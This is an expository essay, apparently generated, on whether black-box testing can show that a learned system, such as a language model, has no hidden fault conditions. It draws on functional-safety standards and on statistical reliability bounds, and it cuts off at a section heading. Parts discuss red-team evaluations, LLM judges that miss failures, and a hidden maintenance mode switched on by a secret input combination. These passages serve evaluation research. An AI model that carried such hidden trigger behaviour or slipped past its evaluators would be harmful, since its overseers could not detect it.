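# Whether behavioural testing can establish that a learned system lacks hidden fault conditions

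## What is a hidden fault condition, and how does a specification expose it?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the circuit that shuts down a reactor, the controller that stops a press when a hand crosses the guard, or the software that brakes a car. Engineers learn how such equipment might fail by running it and watching what it does, and by reading the documents that set out what it must do and how it was built.

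This equipment increasingly contains learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a designer wrote. Examples include most camera systems that detect pedestrians and the large language models behind chat assistants. A learned system has no design document of the usual sort, so most of the evidence about its safety comes from behavioural (black-box) testing, in which testers judge a system only by its outputs on chosen inputs.

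A hidden fault condition is a set of inputs or internal states in which a system would fail dangerously, but which has not appeared in testing. Safety engineers worry about such conditions in learned systems. Ordinary software has them too, but an engineer can often find one by studying the right documents, before anyone encounters it in use.

### Faults, failures and triggers

A fault is a defect in a system, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that occurs when an input or state activates the fault. A fault can exist for years before it causes a failure, and a fault that is never activated does no damage.

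Engineers sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks, at a time nobody can predict exactly. A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the condition that triggers it recurs. Replacing the unit does not help, because the new unit has the same mistake. Under the definition in IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable equipment, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate a systematic failure. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report on AI in safety functions, adopts that definition unchanged. According to slides from the IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, designers in the 1970s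 concentrated on random hardware failures, and systematic failures needed much more attention as systems grew complex.

Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) describes them as certain to occur whenever circumstances activate the fault. Only the circumstances are a matter of chance. Some faults cause failures on almost any input, while others need a very specific and unusual combination of circumstances.

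Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give this a mathematical form. Let D be the set of all inputs that a program can receive, including garbled data from faults elsewhere in the plant. For each input d in D the output is either correct or incorrect, and nothing random decides which. What varies is how often each d turns up. A probability distribution over D describes that, and engineers call it the operational profile. Write T for the trigger set, meaning all the inputs on which a fault is active and the output is wrong. The probability of failure on demand is then the total probability that the profile gives to T:

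pfd = Σ P(d), summed over every d in T

T is a property of the program, while P depends on where the program is installed. Moving an unchanged program to another plant may therefore raise its failure probability from zero to an intolerable level.

Many programs also carry memory from one input to the next. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat the whole sequence of inputs since the last reset as a single input d. By this definition, one input to a chat assistant is the entire conversation so far, and nobody will ever try more than a tiny fraction of D.

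A tester also needs a test oracle, which is a source of information for deciding whether each output was right. For a thermostat, the oracle can be a number in a requirement. For a program that summarises medical notes, it may be a doctor's opinion, and if the doctor overlooks an error, the failure stays hidden even though the test produced it. Ladkin and Littlewood accept statistical claims about reliability only if failure detection is perfect, with every failure recorded and no false alarms.

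### From the hazard to the line of code

Conventional safety engineering starts with hazards rather than code. A hazard is any potential source of harm, such as a reactor vessel overheating in a chemical plant. Engineers address a hazard with a safety function, which must work to reach or keep a safe state when that hazard arises. For the reactor, the function might open a relief valve and start emergency cooling when the temperature climbs. According to SOE's *SILs explained*, a guide for practising engineers, a hazard analysis yields the list of safety functions, and a risk assessment then determines how dependable each one has to be.

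IEC 61508 grades that dependability in four safety integrity levels (SILs). A level applies to a safety function, so calling an operating system "SIL 3" without naming a function conveys very little. Ladkin and Littlewood give the ceilings from the 2010 edition, which is still the published one. A third edition is in its final vote, which closes on 13 November 2026 according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*.

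| Level | Function that acts on demand: probability of failure per demand | Function that runs continuously: probability of failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |

Not every failure of a safety function is dangerous. If a sensor glitch looks like a temperature spike and the relief valve stays shut, the function has failed, but nobody is at risk because nothing is wrong in the vessel.

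*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how the car industry gets from a hazard to a program under ISO 26262, the automotive version of IEC 61508. For example, to counter the hazard of following another vehicle too closely, engineers write a safety goal, refine it into functional requirements and then technical requirements, and finally write separate requirements for hardware and software. The result is a functional specification, which is a written statement of what the system must and must not do under every stated condition. The engineers then design the architecture and each unit, and write the code. At each step, somebody checks the new work against the previous document. Once the code is written, testers check the units, the assembled software and the whole system against the corresponding documents.

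The chain lets an engineer find a fault condition without waiting for it to occur. Suppose the reactor vessel's relief valve is required to open if the temperature rises more than five degrees in ten seconds. One piece of code calculates the rate of rise from timestamped readings, another compares it with the limit and drives the valve, and the programmer records which requirement each piece serves. A reviewer can use this record to check that every requirement has code, since one without code means a missing function. The reviewer can also check that all the code serves a requirement, and may find a branch that skips the valve command whenever two particular buttons are down at power-up. No requirement matches this branch, so somebody has to explain what it is for. The reviewer can find it without pressing the buttons or estimating how often anyone will.

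Tests can help expose hidden fault conditions if the testers can see the code. Rushby discusses DO-178B, a set of guidelines for airborne software under which engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests run. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. If none of these tests run a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains a function nobody asked for.

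Gaps in the record cause a different kind of problem. Ladkin and Littlewood pass on a story about the Linux kernel, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator. Somebody mistook this for an oversight and wrote code to clear the memory, and the generator stopped working effectively.

All of this goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Rushby divides it into claims about what must not happen and how often, evidence about the system and its construction, and an argument that the evidence justifies the claims. Salay and Czarnecki value the safety case for its unbroken path from the finished software back to the hazards.

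Tracing code to requirements will catch a function that nobody requested, but not a requirement that is itself wrong. This is a large gap, and practitioners know it. Rushby thinks wrong requirements are the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He therefore distinguishes correct software, which meets its requirements, from perfect software, which never fails however long it runs and so also needs the right requirements. The founders of the present approach did not promise a complete list of dangers either. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, recalls that IEC 61508 replaced an older ideal of finding and fixing everything that could go dangerously wrong, which had come to look Sisyphean. The newer aim was to reduce risk to an acceptable level. A comparison with learned systems should therefore not overstate what ordinary engineering achieves.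 Reading a design reveals only the conditions that somebody put into it and many of the hazards that somebody thought of.

### A maintenance mode and a GPS jammer

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a condition that a long operating record can miss entirely. Some software in critical uses has a debug or maintenance mode that gives technicians access to the program's internal data. A specific combination of inputs switches this mode on, and while it is on, the program's critical function routinely fails. The developer and maintainers know the combination, but an engineer judging the software by its record for use in a new application may well not know it. The maintainer gives the engineer logs of normal operation, which usually contain no maintenance sessions because common sense suggests those sessions are irrelevant to operational use.

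The client carefully reproduces the old operating conditions except for one input, the combination that switches the mode on, which turns up in the new application infrequently but not rarely. In the formula, T always contained this input, but the old profile gave it probability zero. If the new profile gives it a probability of one in a thousand demands, the mode's contribution to the failure probability rises from zero to one in a thousand, and a function that looked good enough for SIL 4 no longer qualifies even for SIL 3. There was nothing wrong with the old log, and one a hundred times as long from the same kind of operation would also have contained no trace of the mode.

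Ladkin and Littlewood draw a statistical lesson from this case, that past and future profiles must be identical and a match at all points but one is not enough. The case also shows the value of documents. Somebody built the mode on purpose, so it has a branch in the code and, in any properly documented program, a place in the design. An engineer with access to either could have found it without running the program. Whether the mode counts as a fault depends on the specification. It is a useful feature to the maintainer, but becomes a defect when the client's specification requires the critical function to work on every input. The example is a scenario, not an accident report. Ladkin and Littlewood credit it to a personal communication from Rainer Faller and name no plant where it happened.

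The other example goes the opposite way. Assessors were examining how some moderately critical software depended on its surroundings, and its developer assured them that it did not rely on GPS, the satellite navigation system. No function needed a location, the developers had tried to avoid such a dependency, and they knew of no external library in the program that relied on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

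This account is also second-hand. Ladkin and Littlewood got it from the software engineer Martyn Thomas, without the product's name or the mechanism of the failure. It is still easy to believe. *Global Navigation Space Systems* (2011), the report of a Royal Academy of Engineering study that Thomas chaired, found that a surprising number of systems shared a dependency on GPS, often where people expected them to be independent of one another. Many, including data networks and mobile phone networks, use GPS only as a clock. A program that doesn't use location could plausibly depend on GPS through a network that takes its time from the satellites.

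Reading the developers' own account would not have revealed the condition, because that account was wrong. They had defined D too narrowly, leaving out the presence of a satellite signal because they did not think of it as an input. A test exposed the mistake because the assessors were looking for environmental dependencies, suspected GPS, and had a device that removed only the GPS signal. If they had watched the software through a thousand ordinary days with good reception, they would have seen it run perfectly. The condition could also arise outside the laboratory, since by 2011, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering, anybody could buy a jammer over the internet, although using one in the United Kingdom was illegal.

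### What a learned system has instead

A learned system has training data, an objective, an architecture and weights in place of an ordinary program's specification, design and source code. The training data might be a million street scenes with a label on each pedestrian. The objective, or loss function, is the formula that scores the system's outputs during training. The architecture is the arrangement of the system's computing units. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts to improve the score.

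Banks and Ashmore, in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, assert that training data captures the requirements that the trained algorithm should satisfy, and conclude that any safety argument has to examine how the data captures them. Salay and Czarnecki disagree that a training set is an adequate substitute for a specification. Both have a point. A picture of a woman on a crossing, labelled "pedestrian", is a requirement of a kind, but it covers only one picture, whereas a single sentence in a specification can cover infinitely many cases, including cases nobody has photographed. The data also tends to include few examples of dangerous situations, which matter most but are rare. Salay and Czarnecki have the stronger case when the aim is to find hidden fault conditions, since the search is for behaviour on inputs that are not in the training set.

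The sentence missing from a specification can be hard to write. Salay and Czarnecki, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, consider how to specify pedestrian recognition. Rules define the category "pedestrian" only in part, and people need examples to fill in the rest. This difficulty is a large part of the reason for using a learned system.

The objective and the architecture don't contain the missing list either. The same scoring formula can train a network to recognise tumours or traffic signs. Even data, objective and architecture together do not determine the behaviour. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) cites work by Ross Anderson's group on networks whose decisions depend on the order in which they received their training data. Two teams could therefore use the same data, objective and architecture and end up with different trigger sets.

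The weights do determine the network's behaviour, so anyone with the weights, the architecture and enough computing power can work out what the network will do on a given input. It is hard to work backwards from a dangerous output to all the inputs that would produce it. In ordinary code, the maintenance mode is a branch with its condition written next to it. In a neural network, the same behaviour would come from the combined effect of a great many weights, most of which also contribute to the network's normal work. According to *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, neural networks lack the full description of behaviour that engineers can analyse in ordinary software. Inspection and walkthrough, the standard ways of reading a program for errors, therefore have no such description to examine.

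According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, engineers making a safety case for a learned system cannot trace its behaviour to individual statements in a specification, because they have data and a loss function instead. They may also be unable to test each protection alone. In ordinary safety software, each measure against a hazard is usually separate, so engineers can test it by itself. In a learned system, the measure may consist of extra training examples, whose effect on the finished network is uncertain and can be disturbed by examples added later against another hazard. If engineers could extract a complete and readable account of the network's behaviour, they could in theory apply the existing standards to it, but the text considers this generally the harder approach.

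A partial substitute would be a model that is traceable in Ladkin's sense, meaning that it can produce, on request, a chain of reasoning that justifies its answer. A medical imaging system, for example, might list the anatomy it has identified and the areas that look abnormal, which could help a doctor catch a bad answer. Unlike the trace between code and requirement, this trace accompanies an answer to an input that has already arrived, so it doesn't show in advance which inputs will cause failures.

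Testing therefore has to reveal much of what reading the code reveals in ordinary software. We need to know whether tests can find a condition that nobody knows about, and whether passed tests can show that no such condition exists. A single failure is enough to show that tests can find one in a given case, as happened with the jammer, but the right inputs are hard to choose when D is vast and T may be minute. Showing that no condition exists takes more than any single result, because the claim covers all the inputs that nobody tried. That claim may be that T is empty, or only that T has very little probability under a stated operational profile.

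## How much does a long run of passed tests prove?

Passed tests can show that a program's trigger set is empty only if they cover every possible input. A long run of passed tests can support the weaker claim that an input is very unlikely to fall in that set, and how unlikely depends on the number of tests.

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, and let each of n tests be an independent draw from the operational profile. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who accepts a one-in-twenty risk of mistaking luck for reliability sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

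(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For a tester who accepts only a one-in-a-hundred risk, the logarithm is −4.6 and the limit is 4.6/n. After 3,000 clean tests, "95% confidence" means only that either the failure probability is below one in a thousand or the tester got a lucky result that had less than a 5% chance of occurring. If one test fails, the 3 in the 95% limit of 3/n becomes about 4.7, and the tester needs over 50% more tests to support the same claim.

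*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models that translate plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a formal modelling language for engineers. All 604 cases ended without a conformance error, which puts the failure probability below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to conformance errors in further cases from the same mixture of four models. A translation that follows SysML v2's rules but misstates the request could still pass.

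Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same arithmetic to the safety integrity level (SIL) ceilings of IEC 61508. The table gives the number of demands, or hours of operation, that must pass without failure.

| Level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 46 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
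| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |

Thirty thousand demands may be feasible on a test bench, but three hundred million hours is about 34,000 years. Rushby puts the practical limit of this kind of testing at a failure probability of about one in 10,000, and notes that engineers have used such testing to assess a reactor protection system. But Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated to assessors that the software in a safety function meets its reliability requirement, although they think this should be routine.

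### One failure in a billion missions

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is stricter than SIL 4. Rushby explains where it comes from. A type of airliner with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If the design has 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and none may happen in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10^-9 per hour.

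Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for a first failure. Ten copies would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. These figures are optimistic, because a test that stops at its first failure leaves a very large statistical error. By the 3/n rule, a claim at 95% confidence needs 3 × 10^10 hours without a failure, which would take about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

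Developers normally fix the faults they find, and the improvement from fix to fix might let them predict reliability without the long wait. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Assuming that this trend would continue indefinitely, they calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

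The paper makes an exception for systems that receive few inputs during a mission and can be tested quickly, because fewer inputs reduce the number of tests required and faster test equipment shortens each one. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to reach the one-in-a-billion region is 1.32 years. At one input a month, it is 16 days.

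Butler and Finelli did not think this would help the engineers they had in mind. A flight control system needs at least ten inputs a second, and nobody can slow it down for a test. Systems that receive inputs less often usually do more computation on each one, so a tenth of a second per input is unrealistic. The tester must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

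### What an assessor may believe before the first test

Perhaps an assessor who already has good reason to trust a program should need fewer tests. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor can express such reasons in a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and revise it as the test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), began with an assessor who has no prior knowledge and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another year, and an assessor who wants even odds on a billion hours must first observe a billion hours without a failure. Claiming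 much more than this requires other evidence, such as the quality of the development process or the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that none of these sources was strong enough to support claims as extreme as those made for aircraft.

Littlewood later proposed a different kind of prior belief, and Rushby develops it. The assessor estimates the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, instead of guessing a failure rate. In the worst case an imperfect program always fails, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of imperfection. Careful specification, review and mathematical proof all bear on that estimate, so the documents in a safety case can inform the calculation.

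An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

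A simple case shows how much a prior belief is worth. Suppose the assessor gives probability θ to the program being perfect and has no other opinion. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the target p*, where a bad program is hardest to tell from a good one. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the program meets the target is

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n)

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a system meets the SIL 4 ceiling of one failure in 10,000 demands, and let θ be the assessor's prior probability that the failure rate is zero. The assessor needs about 7,500 clean tests if θ = 0.9, 29,400 if θ = 0.5, and 51,400 if θ = 0.1, so the number of tests varies by a factor of about seven across a very wide range of prior belief. A vaguer belief may not help at all. An assessor who is 80% sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand has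 not ruled out a rate of exactly two in 10,000, and under the least favourable prior, no number of clean tests will establish the SIL 4 figure.

It's hard to justify a large θ for most learned systems. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that we should always expect occasional wrong answers from an AI system, because it picks the most probable output rather than a certain one. An assessor might still believe that a system is perfect in some narrow respect, but the usual grounds for such a belief are a specification, a design and a code review, which learned systems mostly lack. Later work has therefore looked for prior evidence in operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer deploys vehicles in stages and uses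 the safe operation so far to justify the next stage. It also describes methods that carry over evidence from before a software change, if the assessor has grounds to think the change was an improvement.

### When the arithmetic applies

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are independent, the oracle detects every failure, and the tests have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood want every safety case that relies on such a number to include documents establishing that these conditions hold.

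Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic. A language model that chooses its words partly at random can meet this requirement if we treat the random numbers as part of the input. Repeating prompts is a bigger problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave each model 90 prompts and collected 9,000 outputs, or 100 for each prompt. If a test like this found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for those 90 prompts would be 3/9,000, or 0.03%. But if failure depends mainly on which prompt the model receives, the tester has only 90 trials from which to judge other prompts, and the limit for those is 3/90, or 3.3%.

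Published results can lead readers to make the same mistake. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each AI developer it covered. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, and Anthropic's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. If a developer reports 0% without saying how many trials there were, nobody can calculate a limit. With only one result per developer, the audit cannot show how common these practices are.

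Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to executions that may depend on one another. Their model has two unknowns, the probability that an execution fails and the probability that it fails when the previous one did. The assessor no longer has to assume independence, but must state and defend beliefs about how likely a failure is to raise, or to lower, the probability that the next execution fails.

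The tests of a learned system may also not be independent of its training. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on certification from the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, describes a pneumonia detector built on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its developers first split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training data and the data used to check the result. The network could score well by remembering features of individual patients. Its performance fell when a later version took account of this.

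The oracle can be the slowest part of a test even for ordinary software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes automated tests of a control algorithm already in service. The algorithm alone could process about a million cases a second on one processor core, but only 320 a second with the oracle running. A claim of one failure in a million at 99% confidence requires 4.61 million tests, which would take under five seconds without the oracle and four hours with it. Four hours is acceptable, and Ashmore uses the example to argue that quantified reliability is more practical than engineers assume. But his oracle was an executable formal specification, and the lack of one is the original difficulty in testing a learned system.

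Without an agreed definition of failure, the number of failures depends on what the testers count. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* reports results under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful outputs, another adds outputs where the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest also includes gibberish. For Gemma, a family of open models from Google, 14.14% of outputs were in the non-refusal category. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, 6.10% were gibberish. The choice of definition can therefore change which model looks better, even when the outputs are the same.

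If an oracle misses failures at random, we can calculate how much this weakens the limit. When it misses a fraction m of them, the chance that a test produces a recorded failure is p(1 − m), and the limit on p becomes 3/(n(1 − m)). Missing half the failures doubles the limit, and missing nine in ten multiplies it by ten. But misses are often not random. A doctor who does not know about a rare drug interaction will miss it in every summary, no matter how many they review.

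The input distribution is even harder to establish. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. The table requires only 30 or 46 million. But each input is the whole sequence from start-up to shutdown, and a sequence that long almost certainly occurs only once. The client would have to show that future use will involve the same sequences in the same proportions, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could do this. Long conversations with a chat assistant have the same problem.

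Wiesbrock gives an example of how the proportions of test cases affect measured accuracy. A network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. Both figures are correct for their samples, but in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the network would be right 90.7% of the time. Wiesbrock proposes modelling the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system is to work, and assigning a probability to each combination of conditions.

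The cost of a mismatch has a simple form. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test distribution and the real one give to any set of inputs. The tests limit the probability of the trigger set under the test distribution to 3/n, so its probability in use is at most

3/n + δ

More tests reduce only the first term. In the maintenance-mode example, all the added risk came from δ.

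### Ten million prompts

Suppose a developer runs ten million prompts through a language model, every answer is acceptable, and all three conditions hold. The failure probability is then below 3 in ten million at 95% confidence, which is over 300 times better than the SIL 4 ceiling for a function that acts on demand. But if the model answers a billion requests a day, this result is consistent with anything from zero to about 300 failures a day, and the developer cannot tell from the test where in that range the true number lies. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion prompts with no unacceptable answers.

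Whether 300 failures a day matter depends on what counts as a failure. Nobody will mind a clumsy sentence, but if a failure is a wrong dose that a patient then takes, the developer has not shown that the system is safe enough. SIL 4 offers little guidance here, because a function that only just met its limit could fail 100,000 times in a billion demands.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) relates the number of tests needed to how bad a wrong decision would be. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. In the paper's example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To approve the model, this regulator needs 915 clean trials if the harm rate of concern is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. According to the paper,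 the first number is comfortably within reach of current practice and the last is out of reach.

A company that expects to serve a billion prompts a day can run 92,097 test prompts, or even ten million, without difficulty. A language model is close to Butler and Finelli's exception here, since testers can run many copies at once and don't have to wait for real users. Choosing the prompts and judging the answers are more likely to be difficult.

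If a person needs one minute to judge an answer, judging ten million answers takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. A developer will probably use another language model as the judge, which makes the test practical, but the limit then depends on m, the fraction of failures that the judge misses. To estimate m, the developer needs a collection of genuine failures, which a clean run doesn't provide. The developer can use failures collected from older models, or written by hand, to measure how well the judge recognises those kinds of failure, but not how well it recognises others.

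The choice of prompts limits the inference even more. If one request in a thousand next month is of a kind absent from the test, perhaps because users have connected the model to a new tool, then δ is at least 0.001. The term 3/n falls to that level after 3,000 tests, and the other 9,997,000 prompts hardly improve the result. In the worst case, the model fails on all the new requests, a million times a day. If it fails on one in a hundred of them, it still fails 10,000 times a day. When tests are easy to run, the oracle and the distribution will usually limit the inference long before the number of tests does.

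Developers can reduce δ by sampling from real traffic. A company with an assistant already in service can replay yesterday's requests through a new model, which leaves only the difference between yesterday's requests and tomorrow's. However, replayed conversations contain the old model's replies, and a user might have responded differently to the new model. For a new product, a staged release also provides real traffic, at some risk to the first users.

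Testers can also spoil a good sample by choosing when to stop. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds a failure, retrains, and tests again until a run comes out clean. If each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, one in 20 equally bad versions will pass on average. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the related problem of when to stop testing a single system. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however the testers decide to stop. Such a bound suits learned systems better than a rule that allows no failures, but it still requires independent inputs from a single fixed distribution.

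### The case for random sampling

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms make the strongest case for behavioural testing in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They objected that the European Union's draft AI Act, then under negotiation, called for extensive documentation but set no testable standard of quality. They argue that a trustworthy system differs from a careless one only in how precisely its developers have defined the application domain and whether they have tested the system statistically on that domain.

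One argument for behavioural testing starts from the unpredictability of neural networks, which worries safety engineers. Training a network with billions of parameters is so sensitive to small changes that nobody can predict the result from the data and the objective. The network may fail on one input while working on several similar ones. Inspecting the training data therefore cannot establish how the finished network behaves, but measuring its behaviour can. A random sample of inputs gives a valid estimate of the failure rate whether or not anyone understands the network, just as a randomised trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why.

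Under the proposal, developers first define the application domain by describing a process that could produce one random case at a time, including details such as the camera's resolution. They then set minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis. Finally, they draw independent samples from the process and test whether the system meets the requirements. Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the last step with a system that must be more than 90% accurate. At the usual 5% significance level, 94 correct answers out of 100 are not enough to establish this, but 188 out of 200 are.

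In this way, testers can measure the failure rate of a system that has no specification, but the requirements are strict. No information about the test cases may reach the training process, even through what the engineers know. That rules out a fixed public test set for certification, because developers would sooner or later tune their systems to it. The system must also be locked after the test, because any update can make some behaviour better and some worse, and only a new test can measure the effect. Nessler and colleagues admit that the number of samples may be very large, and call the effort inevitable for many applications.

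A valid test of average performance can still miss a hidden fault condition. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If it classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, random sampling will correctly estimate its accuracy as 80%. Sampling equal numbers of each colour and setting a separate requirement for red parts would expose the fault, but somebody would first need a reason from outside the statistics to suspect that colour matters.

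The definition of the domain is another difficulty because it is a text, and Schweighofer and colleagues accept that readers will interpret it slightly differently. They propose to rely on the "average informed user", similar to the average consumer in product liability law. This seems reasonable for a claim of 90% accuracy but much less convincing for a claim of one failure in ten million, because two informed readers could easily disagree about whether one case in a thousand belongs to the domain, and their disagreement would count towards δ.

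Most of the response so far has come from people close to the proposal. TÜV AUSTRIA (2023), where Doms worked, cited the paper in its position on the AI Act and called it alarming that the standards bodies considered functional guarantees unrealistic. *Putting Artificial Intelligence to the Test*, from JKU Linz, where Hochreiter works, reports that the certification scheme behind these ideas began with supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and with applications of low to medium risk. By 2025 TÜV AUSTRIA had audited several systems in production. Schweighofer and colleagues list mistakes its auditors found, including test sets too small for confident conclusions, frames from one video in both the training and test data, and image filters used to imitate operating conditions that nobody had photographed. Some developers had tested a product they meant to sell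 across Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The list supports the view that ordinary practice falls well short of valid sampling, and that an auditor can catch at least some of the mistakes.

*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) presents a similar method, which takes numerical limits from stakeholders, draws a representative sample with help from domain experts, and calculates a confidence interval for the system's performance. The paper applies the method to two AI products. Wiesbrock also bases the test process on representative sampling.

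*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that tests can only refute a claim about an AI system's behaviour, because they can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence, and that the proofs available for traditional systems do not exist for AI systems. This is a sound objection to the claim that the trigger set is empty. But Nessler and colleagues claim that failures are rare in a defined domain, and a sample can support that without proving that there are none.

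Nessler and colleagues state the more serious limits themselves. They regard a mismatch between a system's training data and the data it receives in use as an unsolved problem for certification. They also accept that random sampling does not measure the risk from an attacker, who deliberately picks inputs that would almost never occur in normal use. For chat assistants, they think a developer could define a distribution of typical first prompts and certify the answers to those. But after the first answer, a dissatisfied user rephrases the request, so the next input depends on the last output and the user's goal. They conclude that it is nearly impossible to predict what an assistant might produce for a user who deliberately seeks a particular response.

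## Can searching for faults do better than random testing?

If a fault's trigger set has a probability of one in a million under the operational profile, a tester who samples at random from that profile needs a million tests on average to hit it once. Testers can often find such a fault with far fewer tests by choosing inputs they have some reason to suspect. For example, the assessors who suspected a dependence on GPS needed only a jammer to test for it.

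Testers of learned systems have automated the choice of what to test. In adversarial search, a program alters an input step by step and keeps the changes that bring the output closer to a failure. In automated red-teaming, one language model writes prompts meant to make another misbehave. In scenario generation, which is used for vehicles and robots, a simulator varies the conditions of a journey, such as the speed of a cyclist or the height of the sun, and testers spend most of their runs near the combinations that almost caused a collision. Testers also use coverage measures to track how much of a system the tests have exercised, so that they can target the rest.

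A search that finds a failure proves that a fault exists, but it doesn't show how often the failure will occur in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an optimiser can find failures too rare to occur in practice. An optimiser can also miss failures, because it varies the wrong part of the input or gets stuck where no small change helps. A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret, and the 3/n limit does not apply because the tests did not come from the operational profile.

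### Making failures common and correcting for it

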